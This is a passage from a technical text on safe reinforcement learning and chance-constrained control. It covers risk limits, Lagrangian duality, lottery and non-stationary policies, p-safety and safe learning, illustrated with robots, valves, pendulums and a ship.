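In the earlier example of a robot with a dock, a hall, a ramp and an edge, the program rules out the only action at the edge after the first fall. It then rules out going forward on the ramp the next time the robot tries it, and reversing on the ramp the first time the robot slips to the edge while reversing. Once the ramp has no actions left, the program rules out going forward from the hall the next time that move takes the robot to the ramp. This leaves the dock and the hall as safe states. The four-step algorithm gives the same answer but needs to know the transitions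 in advance.

The table does not depend on the reward, so the program can use it again for a different task in the same surroundings. Castellano and colleagues also bound the expected number of samples needed to find every dangerous action. If there are N pairs of state and action, the smallest nonzero transition probability is ρ, and damage can take up to L steps to appear, the bound is

(L + 1)(N/ρ) ln(N + 1).

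For 100 pairs, ρ = 0.01 and L = 5, the bound is about 277,000 samples. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, it rises to about 2.8 billion. The expected number is finite, but without a lower bound on ρ the program cannot determine when it has found the last dangerous action. An action that has caused no damage in 10,000 trials may still have a risk of one in a million. The program also has to cause some damage during training, because it can identify dangerous actions only by the damage they cause.

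Under constant Gaussian noise, every action carries some risk, so this rule would exclude them all. Castellano and colleagues also consider a weaker constraint that allows up to M damaging events in any run. They add the remaining allowance to the state, which turns the problem back into one with a zero limit. This helps a robot that may scrape a door frame once on its way to a safe room, but not a system that keeps running and is certain to keep failing, because its failures eventually exceed any finite allowance.

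## Maximising reward under a limit on the chance of ever failing

Limits on discounted or average cost are convenient because they apply to sums, but a system can meet them and still be certain to fail. A designer may instead want to maximise reward, or equivalently minimise cost, while keeping the chance of ever failing at or below δ. This problem is harder because the best action can depend on the whole history, including whether a failure has already happened.

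### Dividing the risk among the steps

The simplest approach gives each step its own allowance. If the per-step risk at step t is never above δₜ, and the allowances add up to δ, then the chance of ever failing is at most δ by Boole's inequality. The numbers 1/t² add up to π²/6, so one possible choice is

δₜ = 6δ/(π²t²).

For δ = 10%, this allows a risk of 6.1% at the first step, 0.061% at the tenth and 0.00061% at the hundredth.

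Keeping to these allowances is enough to meet the overall limit, but it can rule out good policies. Suppose a robot has to cross a road at step 50, with a 1% risk of failure, and faces no other danger. Its total risk is far below the 10% limit, but the allowance at step 50 is only 0.0024%. Iterative risk allocation methods reduce this problem by moving unused allowance to the steps that need it, which works best when the dangers come at predictable times.

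Reallocating the risk allowance between steps does not help if the actual risk cannot fall fast enough. In the system x' = x + u + w with Gaussian noise, the per-step risk is at least 0.0063% under every policy, and the allowance above drops below that at step 31. Any other sequence of allowances with a finite sum also drops below it eventually. No policy can meet the limit in this system, because every policy is certain to fail eventually.

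Many planners for finite missions instead limit the sum of the chances of being unsafe at each step, even though this sum counts a lasting failure again at every step. Over an infinite horizon, if a drone has a 1% chance of crashing at the first step and no risk of crashing afterwards, the sum is infinite, because a crashed drone stays crashed, which adds 1% at every step. Any finite limit on the sum therefore rules out all risk of permanent failure.

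The repeated counting also worsens performance over finite horizons. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* compares an exact method with a 2015 method by Masahiro Ono and co-workers that uses Boole's inequality. In one test, a vehicle has to stay safe with probability at least 60%, although the positions with the lowest cost are unsafe. The exact method achieves an expected cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the older one.

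In another test, the goal is to maximise a fishery's catch over 100 steps while keeping at least a 75% chance that the stock never falls below 13 units. Below that level the stock almost never recovers, so the older method counts a single collapse again at every remaining step and finds no policy that meets the limit. The exact method finds one that catches about 130 units.

### Turning the chance of failure into a sum

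Cordiano and colleagues solve the infinite-horizon problem without Boole's inequality. They minimise a discounted cost under an undiscounted limit on the chance of ever failing, and add three variables to the state. The table shows these variables for a run of the one-dimensional example with safe set [−4, 4] and discount factor γ = 0.95.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
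| No failure so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First failure now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discount | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The first added variable records whether a failure has occurred. This is enough for a finite mission, because the variable's expected value at the last step is the chance of completing the mission safely. An infinite horizon has no last step, so Cordiano and colleagues add a marker that equals 1 only at the first failure. The marker's expected sum over all steps is the chance of ever failing.

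The problem now has the form of a CMDP, so an adjustable penalty weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, can again replace the limit. For a given λ, the controller minimises the expected discounted cost plus a single penalty of λ at the first failure. Dynamic programming solves this by setting the value of every state to zero, then repeatedly replacing each value with the lowest achievable sum of the present cost, any penalty and the expected value at the next state.

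The algorithm then calculates the resulting policy's chance of ever failing, p, and updates the price:

λ ← max{0, λ + α(p − δ)}.

The step size α shrinks over time, for example as 1/k at update k. If no policy can meet the limit, the penalty for failure keeps growing. The right penalty depends on the starting state but stays fixed during a run.

The third variable is necessary because the cost is discounted and the failure penalty is not. Suppose a shortcut saves 10 units of cost but carries a 1% risk of failure. With a failure penalty of 400, the expected penalty for taking the shortcut is 4 units at every step. With γ = 0.95, the discounted saving is above 4 units up to step 17 and below 4 from step 18. The best action at the same place therefore changes with time, and the controller can work out how much time has passed from the discount variable.

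### Why a single price is enough

For any λ ≥ 0, the lowest value of cost + λ(p − δ) is at most the lowest cost of a permitted policy, because λ(p − δ) is zero or negative for every permitted policy. Strong duality means that the two are equal for the best λ, so the designer can replace the limit with a penalty λ(p − δ) without changing the optimal value.

Cordiano and colleagues prove this by mixing policies. Suppose one policy has a 5% chance of ever failing and an expected cost of 100, while another has a 15% chance and an expected cost of 60. A controller that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them has a 10% chance of ever failing and an expected cost of 80. The lowest expected cost under a 10% limit is therefore at most 80.

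The same argument works for any two policies and any coin, so the lowest cost is a convex function of the risk limit. A convex function has a supporting line at every interior point, which is a line that touches the curve there and never rises above it. The negative of the supporting line's slope at δ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The proof needs a policy whose chance of failing is strictly below δ, so it does not cover a limit of zero.

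The proof uses the coin toss, so strong duality alone does not guarantee that a policy without randomisation can achieve the lowest cost.

### Learning the costs in advance

Solving a separate dynamic programme for every penalty weight λ and every starting state is too slow when the states are continuous. Cordiano and colleagues therefore train two neural networks. One estimates the lowest cost after a failure, when the limit no longer constrains the controller. The other takes λ as an input and estimates J, the lowest sum of cost and penalty before a failure. For a new starting state, the program finds the λ that maximises J − λδ. The controller then chooses each action by looking one step ahead.

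Standard neural networks can represent only continuous functions, and Cordiano and colleagues present a proof that J is continuous. Their proof requires late failures to become rare at the same rate for all policies and starting states, which is not always true. In the earlier example x' = 2xw with safe set [−1, 1], the system never fails if it starts at 0 and is certain to fail if it starts anywhere else, so J jumps by λ at 0. A network may still work well where J has no such jump.

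They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that moves 0.8 units per step in a direction it chooses, with bounded noise. It starts above a rectangular obstacle and aims for a point below it, with a 10% limit on the chance of ever hitting the obstacle. They compared the method with model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. This controller planned six steps ahead and tried to avoid the obstacle under each of 25 random noise sequences.

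| | Learned controller | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that hit the obstacle | 4.5% | 17% |
| Average discounted cost | 528 | 672 |
| Average time per decision | 0.01 s | 2.94 s |

The predictive controller had a limit of 10 seconds per decision and often reached it near the obstacle. With more noise samples it would probably have been safer, but also slower. The learned controller has a lower cost partly because it stops avoiding the obstacle after a first hit and takes the lowest-cost path through it. This is reasonable for a forbidden zone that a vehicle can cross, but not for a wall.

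The learned controller did not meet the limit everywhere. Of 185 starting positions, 168 had a failure rate of at most 10%, 11 had a rate between 10% and 20%, and the other 6 had higher rates, up to 71%. The theory applies to exact solutions, and Cordiano and colleagues leave bounds on the learning error to future work.

### Why a fixed policy can fail

Most reinforcement-learning programs look for a stationary policy, which chooses actions in the same way on every visit to a state. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, show that this restriction can rule out every useful policy. They maximise the chance of reaching a goal under a limit on the chance of ever failing, where both the goal and the unsafe set are absorbing.

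Their example has three states: start, goal and failure. At the start, the controller can wait, which changes nothing, or take a risky action. With one choice of numbers, the risky action leads to the goal with probability 9%, to failure with probability 1% and back to the start with probability 90%. The limit on the chance of ever failing is 9%.

A stationary policy that takes the risky action with any positive probability keeps taking it with that probability until the task ends, and it fails with probability 10%. Taking the risky action less often only delays the outcome. The only stationary policy the limit permits is to wait forever, which never reaches the goal.

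| Policy | Fails | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |
| Take the risk once in 1,000 steps on average | 10% | 90% |
| Take the risk at every step | 10% | 90% |
| Lottery: 90% always risk, 10% always wait | 9% | 81% |
| Take the risk for 21 steps, then wait | 8.9% | 80.2% |
| Take the risk for 22 steps, then wait | 9.02% | 81.1% |

The controller runs the lottery once, at the start, and keeps to the result. This policy uses exactly the permitted risk, and no policy within the limit achieves a higher reward. The timed policy needs no randomness and achieves almost as much reward, but a 22nd risky step would exceed the limit.

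The gap is even larger if the odds are 99 to 1 and the limit is 0.99%. The best stationary policy still never reaches the goal, while a lottery reaches it with probability 98%.

A controller can also match the lottery without remembering the draw. At each step, it takes the risky action with the probability that the lottery would have drawn "always risk", given that the system has not left the start. This probability is 90% at first, about 50% after 21 steps and 4% after 50. The risk per step therefore shrinks fast enough for its sum over all steps to stay finite, whereas under a stationary policy it stays constant for as long as the system is at the start.

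For larger finite problems, Omidi and colleagues use linear programming to compute an optimal policy, which follows one stationary policy and switches once, at a random time, to another. In a six-state example with a 15% limit on the probability of failure, the first policy alone would reach the goal 59% of the time and fail 19% of the time, while the second would reach it 38% of the time and fail 4% of the time. The combined policy reaches the goal 54% of the time and fails exactly 15% of the time.

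### The risk after the lottery

One objection is that the lottery meets the limit only until the controller draws the result. In nine runs out of ten, it draws "always risk", which has a 10% chance of failure. If the controller recalculated then with the same 9% limit, it would not continue.

This may not matter to the owner of a large fleet. If 1,000 robots use the lottery, 90 fail on average, as the limit allows. Also, any limit on the chance of ever failing applies to the chance as seen from the start. During a run, noise moves that chance up or down. Its average over all runs stays the same, so it can drop in some runs only if it rises in others. Even under a policy with no lottery, a robot that has just slipped towards a ledge may have a chance of failing far above the original limit.

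However, by using the lottery, the controller itself raises the risk before anything has happened to the robot. A designer who finds this unacceptable can require the remaining risk to stay within the limit after every history without a failure. The 21-step policy meets this stricter requirement. Its remaining risk is 8.9% at the start, 6.9% after ten steps and zero after the last risky step. In this example, the requirement lowers the chance of reaching the goal by less than one percentage point.

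An optimal policy may also enter the unsafe set on purpose when this lowers the average cost. If the policy's natural risk is 4% and the limit is 10%, it may steer the system into the unsafe set in up to another 6% of runs. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* warns that such policies may be controversial. It recommends this type of limit for tasks that restart repeatedly from the same state and in which the constraint no longer matters once the system has broken it. A warehouse robot that repeats a short trip fits this description better than a power station does.

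### When a deterministic policy is enough

Cordiano and colleagues state that their algorithm converges to a deterministic policy that is optimal and within the limit. The three-state example does not contradict this, because their discount variable also works as a clock. A policy that is stationary in the enlarged state space can therefore take the risky action for 21 steps and then stop.

Their claim is still too strong. Suppose each step outside the goal gives a reward of −1 in the three-state example, with γ = 0.95. If the penalty for failure is slightly above 58.2, the best policy takes the risky action 21 times and has an 8.91% chance of failing. If the penalty is slightly below 58.2, the best policy takes it 22 times and has a 9.02% chance of failing. The updates push the penalty towards 58.2 from both sides, but the policy can keep switching between 21 and 22 risky actions.

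The 21-step plan is within the limit but not optimal, and the 22-step plan exceeds the limit. Choosing between them at random, with an 86% chance of the 22-step plan, is optimal and has exactly a 9% chance of failing. Cordiano and colleagues assume in their proof that the failure probabilities of successive policies converge to that of the final policy, which is not guaranteed here.

The loss is small in this case because each risky action adds little to the total risk. But suppose the risky action immediately ends the task, with a 90% chance of reaching the goal and a 10% chance of failure. Under a 9% limit, a deterministic policy can never take that action, even with a clock, while a lottery can still reach the goal with probability 81%.

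*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* proves that, over finite horizons, a random choice between at most two deterministic policies is enough for optimality. A single deterministic policy is enough if the curve of lowest cost against required safety has no straight segments. For a similar continuous-time problem, Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, require a unique optimal policy for each penalty on failure and a chance of failure that changes continuously with the penalty. The first condition follows from an assumption that links the cost of control to the strength of the noise. They assume the second and conjecture that it holds under mild conditions.

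Continuous noise can also make randomised policies unnecessary. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) proves this for discounted problems with bounded rewards in which no single starting state or next state has positive probability. For any policy in such a problem, some deterministic policy matches its performance, even when there are several rewards or costs. Intuitively, a controller can use the system's exact position in place of a coin flip, for example by going left if the sixth decimal is even and right if it is odd.

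The vehicle in the test by Cordiano and colleagues has continuous noise, so a deterministic optimal policy may well exist. The theorem does not directly cover their problem, because they fix the starting state and do not discount the chance of failure. Even if such a policy exists, the updates to the Lagrange multiplier may not find it.

### A pendulum and a ship

A lottery is useful only when the controller has an aim besides safety. If the only aim is to avoid failure, one stationary policy gives the highest chance of staying safe forever from every state of a finite model. Omidi and colleagues computed this chance for a pendulum that a motor has to keep within 0.3 radians of upright and within a speed limit. They used a grid of 201 by 201 states and 81 possible motor forces.

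In the centre of the permitted region, the pendulum can stay safe forever. In a band of states around this centre, its chance of doing so is between 0 and 1. Omidi and colleagues compared the exact safe centre with the safe sets computed by the discounted method of Akametalu and colleagues. The discounted safe set was slightly too large at discount rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and clearly too large at 0.3. Removing the discount gave the closest match, but the method is then no longer guaranteed to converge.

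The guarantees apply to the finite model rather than the real pendulum. Omidi and colleagues estimated the effect of each action from 100 random disturbances per state, and a sample that size has a 90% chance of missing an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 trials. An estimated chance of exactly 1 may therefore be slightly too high.

The second test is a version of Zermelo's navigation problem, in which a ship tries to reach a port in strong, random wind. The ship fails if it hits an island or leaves the river. It can also anchor forever in a shallow area, which is safe but does not count as reaching the port.

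| Limit on the chance of failing | Reaches port | Anchors forever | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% |
| 15% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% |
| 35% | 66.9% | 0 | 33.1% |

The ship nearly always anchors when the limit is strict. Under the loosest limit, it always heads for the port, and its chance of ever failing is still below what is allowed.

The policy with a random switch did better than a stationary policy built from the same linear programme at nine of the twelve limits tested. The largest relative gain was 16%, at a limit of 6.8%, where the chance of reaching the port rose from 13.8% to 16.0%. The largest absolute gain was from 62.0% to 66.9%, at a limit of about 33%. The gains over the best stationary policy may be smaller, because Omidi and colleagues compared only with the stationary policy their construction produced.

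## Safety up to a goal or stopping time

Some tasks end when the system reaches a goal, such as when a ship reaches port or a drone lands. For these tasks, a designer may want to limit only the failures that happen before the task ends. Wisniewski, Bujorianu and their co-workers have developed this idea since 2017 under the name p-safety. A policy is p-safe from a given starting state if the system reaches the unsafe set before the goal with probability at most p.

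### The risk of failing before the goal

Let R(x) be the probability that a system at x, a safe state outside the goal, fails before it reaches the goal. The system can fail at the next step, or it can move to another safe state and fail later. So

R(x) = κ(x) + the sum of P(x → y)R(y) over all safe states y outside the goal,

where κ(x) is the chance that the next state is unsafe. Goal states add nothing, because the task ends there. This is the usual recursion for the chance of ever failing, with the goal treated as a place where nothing more can go wrong. Reach-avoid supermartingales give upper bounds on the same quantity when the exact recursion is too hard to solve.

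Suppose a robot is trying to open a jammed valve. Each push opens the valve, bursts the pipe or changes nothing. If a push bursts the pipe with probability f and opens the valve with probability g, the recursion becomes R = f + (1 − f − g)R, so

R = f/(f + g).

| Push | Bursts the pipe | Opens the valve | Pipe bursts before the valve opens | Average number of pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
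| Moderate | 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 9.9 |
| Gentle | 0.05% | 1% | 4.8% | 95 |

The gentle push has the lowest risk at each step but the highest risk over the whole task, because the robot needs so many gentle pushes to finish. A controller that minimises per-step risk would therefore choose the worst of the three.

### Planning with expected visit counts

Dynamic programming can find the policy with the lowest R, but a designer usually wants the p-safe policy with the most reward. In that problem, the best action in one state depends on how much risk the policy takes in others. Mazumdar and colleagues solve it with a linear programme adapted from a 2023 paper by Wisniewski and Bujorianu.

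The unknowns are expected visit counts. Let n(x, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state x before the task ends. Three facts connect these counts to the problem:

- The expected reward is the sum of n(x, a) times the reward for taking a in x.
- The chance of failing before the goal is the sum of n(x, a) times the chance that a leads from x straight to an unsafe state.
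- The expected number of visits to a state equals the expected number of arrivals from other visits, plus 1 if the task starts there.

All three are linear in the counts, so a standard solver can maximise the reward while keeping the risk at or below p. The best policy then takes action a in state x with probability n(x, a) divided by the total count for x.

For the valve, suppose the robot should use as few pushes as possible with a risk of at most 1.5%. Hard pushes alone are too risky, and moderate pushes alone take 9.9 attempts on average. The linear programme gives an average of 1.03 hard pushes and 4.70 moderate ones, or 5.73 in total. The robot therefore pushes hard with probability 18% at each attempt and moderately otherwise, which makes its risk exactly 1.5%.

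This policy is stationary. Stationary policies can do badly under a limit on the chance of ever failing, but that difficulty came from an action that waits forever. If every policy ends the task with probability one, a stationary policy can reproduce the expected visit counts of any other policy, including a lottery over policies.

The programme uses one set of counts because the task stops at the first failure. In the 2023 paper, Wisniewski and Bujorianu need two sets of counts because the system can leave the unsafe set and continue to the goal.

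The test problem of Mazumdar and colleagues has a starting state, two states next to danger (A and B), a failure state and a goal. From the start, one action leads to A with probability 90% and to B otherwise, and the other action does the reverse. In both A and B, a risky action leads to the failure state with probability 80% and to the goal otherwise. A cautious action always leads from B to the goal. From A, it leads to the goal with probability 80% and to B with probability 20%. The risky action earns a reward of 2 in A and 4 in B, and every other action earns 1.

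With a risk limit of 50%, the best policy heads for A with probability 46% and for B with probability 54%. It is always cautious in A and always takes the risk in B. It earns 3.97 units on average and fails in exactly half of all runs. A policy that is always cautious never fails, but earns at most 2.18.

Once the robot is in B, its risk under this policy is 80%, well above the 50% limit. If the task had started in B with the same limit, the best policy would take the risky action only 62.5% of the time. The best policy from the start therefore doesn't consist of the best policies from later states, so ordinary dynamic programming fails here.

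### Learning the transition probabilities

The learning algorithm of Mazumdar and colleagues does not know the transition probabilities. It estimates them from how often each transition has occurred, and solves the linear programme again before every episode. Around each estimate P̂ it places a confidence band of half-width

√(4P̂(1 − P̂)L/m) + 14L/(3(m − 1)),

where m is the number of times it has tried the action in that state, and L is the logarithm of twice the number of states times the number of actions times the number of planned episodes, divided by a confidence parameter w. With probability at least 1 − 2w, the bands contain all the true values in every episode.

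The algorithm is optimistic about reward, so it plans with the most favourable transition probabilities inside the bands and adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. It is pessimistic about risk, so it adds three times the sum of an action's half-widths to the estimated chance that the action leads straight to failure. One of the three sums covers the error in that estimate. The other two are needed because the optimistic model and the true one can lie at opposite ends of a band. If the programme has a solution and the true transition probabilities lie inside the bands, the resulting policy is p-safe.

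In early episodes the bands are so wide that the programme has no solution. The algorithm then uses a baseline policy, which requires knowing in advance, for each state, an action that can't lead directly to failure. The baseline takes this action with probability q and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other actions. Its risk at each step is at most 1 − q. If no task lasts longer than H steps, the risk over the whole task is at most H(1 − q), so setting q = 1 − p/H keeps it to at most p. Setting q to 1 would remove the risk, but the algorithm would learn nothing about the other actions while using the baseline.

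The baseline needs to be cautious only in states from which the system can fail at the next step, which Mazumdar and colleagues call the proxy set. The algorithm can explore freely everywhere else, because any run that fails has to pass through the proxy set first. They support this with a lemma that no state outside the proxy set is riskier than any state in it. The lemma is too strong, because under the best policy in their own test problem, the risk is 50% at the start, 80% in B and only 16% in A. But it is true that no outside state is riskier than the riskiest proxy state, which is enough for the argument.

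In the simulation, they set p = 50%, H = 5 and w = 0.01, which gives q = 0.9 and a confidence of 98%. The risk stayed below 50% in every episode, and the gap between the learned policy's reward and the best possible reward shrank as learning went on. Knowing the proxy set reduced the total loss of reward. They leave a mathematical bound on that loss to future work.

In this work, "without any safety violation" means that each episode's policy has a risk of at most p, so the robot can still fail. In this test, a learner that has found the best policy fails in about half of its episodes.

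The bands also make the method slow. If the algorithm plans for 100,000 episodes of the test problem, the programme has no solution under the formula until the learner has tried each of the main actions of a cautious policy about 8,500 times. Until then, the learner follows the baseline, whose actual risk is only about 9%.

### Does every task have to end by a fixed time?

Mazumdar and colleagues assume that every policy ends the task within some fixed number of steps, and that the designer knows an upper bound H on this number. This is much stronger than assuming that the task ends with probability one, which is how they introduce it. The valve task, for example, ends with probability one under every policy, but the chance that it is still going after n moderate pushes is 0.899ⁿ. This is never zero, so no fixed H exists.

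The assumption rules out every loop, because if a system can return to a state it has visited, some policy can take it around the same loop any number of times. The test problem satisfies the assumption because the system can move only from the start to A or B, from A to B, and from A or B to the end, so it finishes in at most three steps. A robot that can return to a room it has left does not satisfy the assumption. Adding a step counter to the state and forcing an end after H steps removes the loops, but this replaces the goal with a deadline and multiplies the number of states by H.

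In a finite model, the recursion and the linear programme at the core of the method also work under the weaker condition that every policy ends the task with probability one, because all expected visit counts are then finite. The baseline's risk is at most (1 − q) times the average number of steps, so a known bound on that average can replace H.

Together, the assumptions imply that a risk-free solution exists. If the robot always takes an action that can't lead directly to failure, it never fails, and since the task has to end, it must end at the goal. The limit p controls how much risk the robot may take for extra reward. In the Gaussian example, every action carries some risk, so there is no risk-free solution.

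### Choosing the end point

Reaching a goal is only one possible end point. The table shows the chance of failure before several end points for the running example x' = 0.5x + w, with Gaussian noise, safe set [−4, 4] and a start at x = 2.

| The task ends | Chance of failing first |
|---|---|
| After 100 steps | about 5% |
| At each step with probability 1% | about 5% |
| When x reaches [−1.5, 1.5] | about 0.25% |
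| Never | 100% |

A fixed deadline is hard to exploit because the controller can't influence it. But safety is required only until the deadline, so a truck that is one step from a cliff when time runs out has met the requirement. The best policy also changes with the time left, because a danger that takes 20 steps to develop doesn't matter when only 19 remain.

The second row is the random stopping time implied by discounting. Rao and colleagues also interpret their discount factor as the probability that an episode continues. The controller can't influence a random shutdown either. At every step the expected time left is the same, so the controller always has a reason to avoid dangers a few steps ahead, though distant dangers count for little.

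A goal usually describes the purpose of a task better than a time limit does. However, the 0.25% figure covers only the time until the system reaches the goal. If the noise continues after that, the system is still certain to leave the safe set eventually.

This changes if the system can remain safe at the goal. Suppose [−1.5, 1.5] represents a sheltered dock, and the noise stays within [−2, 2] once the system has reached it. The whole safe set is then robust invariant from then on, so the chance of ever failing is 0.25%. More generally, if the chance of a later failure is at most r from every state where the system can arrive, the chance of ever failing is at most p + r. A designer who wants lasting safety should therefore include in the goal every condition needed to stay safe there. For example, a drone's goal should be to land at low speed with its rotors off, not just to touch the pad.

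### When the system never reaches the goal

A run that reaches neither the goal nor the unsafe set counts as safe under p-safety. A robot that stays at its dock forever therefore meets the requirement for every p, even if its task was to deliver a parcel. The recursion cannot be used to identify this failure. For this robot, it reduces to R = R, which every number solves, and the true risk is the smallest non-negative solution, 0.

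Mazumdar and colleagues exclude idling by assuming that every task ends. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pan, Wu and colleagues instead require a minimum probability of reaching the goal without a failure on the way, so idle runs count against the policy. Among the policies that meet this requirement, they seek the one with the lowest cost, such as energy use. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treated the same problem for systems without randomness.

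Pan and colleagues' method learns a value V that is −M at the goal and M in the unsafe set, for some constant M. Elsewhere, V is γ times its expected next value, capped at a positive ceiling that can vary by state and helps guide learning. They prove that wherever V is negative, −V/M is a lower bound on the chance of reaching the goal safely.

The discount factor γ makes this bound too low for distant goals. If a policy always reaches the goal after exactly 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the bound is only 37%. The valve example shows that discounting can also change the ranking of policies:

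| Push | True chance of opening the valve safely | Bound with γ = 0.99 | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 98.0% | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| Moderate | 99.0% | 89.1% | 98.0% |
| Gentle | 95.2% | 46.1% | 90.5% |

The hard push ranks first of the three by the bound because it is the fastest. Pan and colleagues therefore divide the bound by a compensation factor, the average of γ to the power of the arrival time over successful runs. The moderate push ranks first again by this corrected estimate, shown in the last column.

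The paper presents the corrected estimate as a guide for training and doesn't claim it as a guaranteed bound. With exact values the bound would hold, because −V/M is never more than the true chance of success times the compensation factor. But the program has to learn both quantities, and if it underestimates the factor, the estimated chance of success is too high. Its convergence theorem guarantees only a policy that is locally optimal for the training objective, and such a policy may not achieve the required chance of success.

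During training, the program reduces cost in states where the estimated chance of success is high enough and improves that chance in all other states. When the two aims conflict in a state that already meets the requirement, the program removes the part of each aim's update that works against the other aim. Pan and colleagues say this typically pushes the chance of success above the required minimum.

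The experiments used simulated robots and required a success probability of 50%. In two tasks with random noise added to the robot's actions, the learned policies reached the goal in 94% of runs for a hopping robot and 80% for a running one, at a lower cost than the other methods. On a navigation task without noise, the success rate was 78%, compared with 62% for the 2024 method after the same amount of training.

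When Pan and colleagues set the required probability to zero for the hopping robot, it stood almost still, so its cost was very low but it rarely reached the goal. Any requirement between 10% and 70% produced high success rates at a moderate cost. At 80% and above, the cost rose sharply and the success rate hardly improved.

### Gaining from an early or late end

A controller that can influence when its task ends may be able to exploit this, for example by failing on purpose to avoid further costs. This can happen even when the chance of ever failing is limited. Suppose a risk-free delivery takes 100 steps at a cost of 1 unit each, and a crash would end it early. A policy with a 5% risk limit can cut its average cost from 100 to about 95 by crashing at the first step in 5% of runs. A designer can prevent this by making a crash cost at least as much as the rest of the delivery would have.

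If the controller earns reward at every step, it gains from delaying the end. Suppose the robot at the valve receives 1 unit per push and has a risk limit of 5%. Gentle pushes have a 4.8% risk and earn 95 units on average, so the best policy is the slowest and most dangerous of the three. The test problem of Mazumdar and colleagues has a milder form of this fault. The risky action earns the same reward whether it leads to the goal or to failure, so only the risk limit favors the goal.

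### When one task follows another

A policy that is p-safe for one delivery may still be unsafe for a robot that makes deliveries for years. If each delivery has a 1% risk of failure, regardless of what happened in earlier ones, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over 100 deliveries and more than 99.99% over 1,000. To keep the total risk over 100 deliveries to 1%, the risk for each delivery can be at most about 0.01%.

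Counting in tasks only replaces short steps with longer ones, so staying safe indefinitely still requires the risks of the individual tasks to add up to a finite number. The robot at the valve cannot meet this requirement, because each valve carries a risk of at least about 1%.

Repetition can also change which action is best. Suppose the robot moves on to a new valve as soon as it has opened one:

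| Push | Average number of pushes until a pipe bursts | Average number of valves opened before that |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 50 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 100 |
| Gentle | 2,000 | 20 |

The gentle push keeps the pipes intact longest but gets the least work done. The moderate push is best if the valves need to be opened, while the gentle push is best if the robot only has to keep the pipes intact until a fixed deadline.

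The sum over tasks also assumes that each task starts in the same condition. Mazumdar and colleagues compute their policy for one given starting state, and its guarantee covers only that state. A robot that returns to the same dock after every delivery may meet this assumption, but one that starts each delivery where the last one ended needs a policy that is p-safe from everywhere a delivery can end. The state may also have to include the robot's battery level and wear.

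### Ending the reward while safety continues

In Rao and colleagues' objective, the stopping time cuts off the task reward, but the requirement to stay safe continues forever. The task is to collect reward, and the system doesn't have to reach a goal set. In p-safety, by contrast, failures after the stopping time don't count.

They prove that capping task values at safety values, as their update does, amounts to a game against an inspector who can halt the run at any step. After a halt, the agent receives a final reward based mainly on the safety value at that point, instead of all further rewards. The inspector picks the moment that leaves the agent with the least. The inspector therefore halts the run where the safety value is lower than the task value, and the agent can gain there only by making its position safer. Where the safety value is higher, the run continues and the agent pursues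 its task. For instance, if future rewards are worth 50 in some state and the safety value there is 10, the state is worth only about 10 to the agent.

This comparison depends on units, since the reward may be in points and the safety margin in metres. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a constant K. Their main theorem needs a K so large that the inspector never halts a run that stays safe. If the largest reward per step is r and the lowest safety value under the safe policies is δ, then

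K ≥ (2 − γ)r/((1 − γ)δ)

is large enough. For γ = 0.99, r = 1 and δ = 0.1, this means a K of at least 1,010. The threat of losing the reward then keeps the agent away from unsafe actions, and the agent doesn't give up any reward as long as it stays safe. As δ approaches zero, the required K grows without limit.

If the conditions hold, the learned policy keeps the system safe at all times under every possible disturbance, and earns the highest reward of any policy that does so. The guarantee covers starting states in the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever under every possible disturbance. Under constant Gaussian noise, the kernel of a bounded safe set is empty, so the guarantee covers no starting states. The theorem also assumes that the learned values come close to a set of values whose policies are all safe. Learning then converges to the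 best values in that set, but the theorem doesn't show that learning gets that close from arbitrary initial values.

Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated tasks with adversarial disturbances. Across 1,500 test runs per task, the highest average safety cost for any task was 0.03 per run. A safety filter, which overrides an ordinary controller only when it gets close to danger, also kept the average safety cost at or below 0.35, but it earned less reward on 10 of the 11 tasks. One standard method that penalizes safety cost averaged 153 on one running task.

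The proof of lasting safety applies to finite models with exact tables of values, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer holds with neural networks. A very large K can also make training unstable, so in practice they tune K by hand and set it as high as they can.

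## Staying safe while learning

A safe final policy is of little use if the system crashes while a program is still learning it. Learning also makes safety over a long horizon harder, because a program that doesn't know which actions are fatal must either risk trying unfamiliar ones or give up the rewards they might bring. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a state in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The learner cannot tell which is which, so without further assumptions no learning method can guarantee a good outcome.

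Trial and error can still work if the learner survives its mistakes. Castellano and colleagues, whose learner rules out an action after its first bad outcome, also analyse a set of machines, some of which cause damage with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1%, the learner uses such a machine 100 times on average before discarding it. Discarding ten of them takes about 1,000 risky attempts and exactly ten damaging events. But if a single event destroys the learner, it cannot go on to identify the other damaging machines.

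### Agents that never stop exploring

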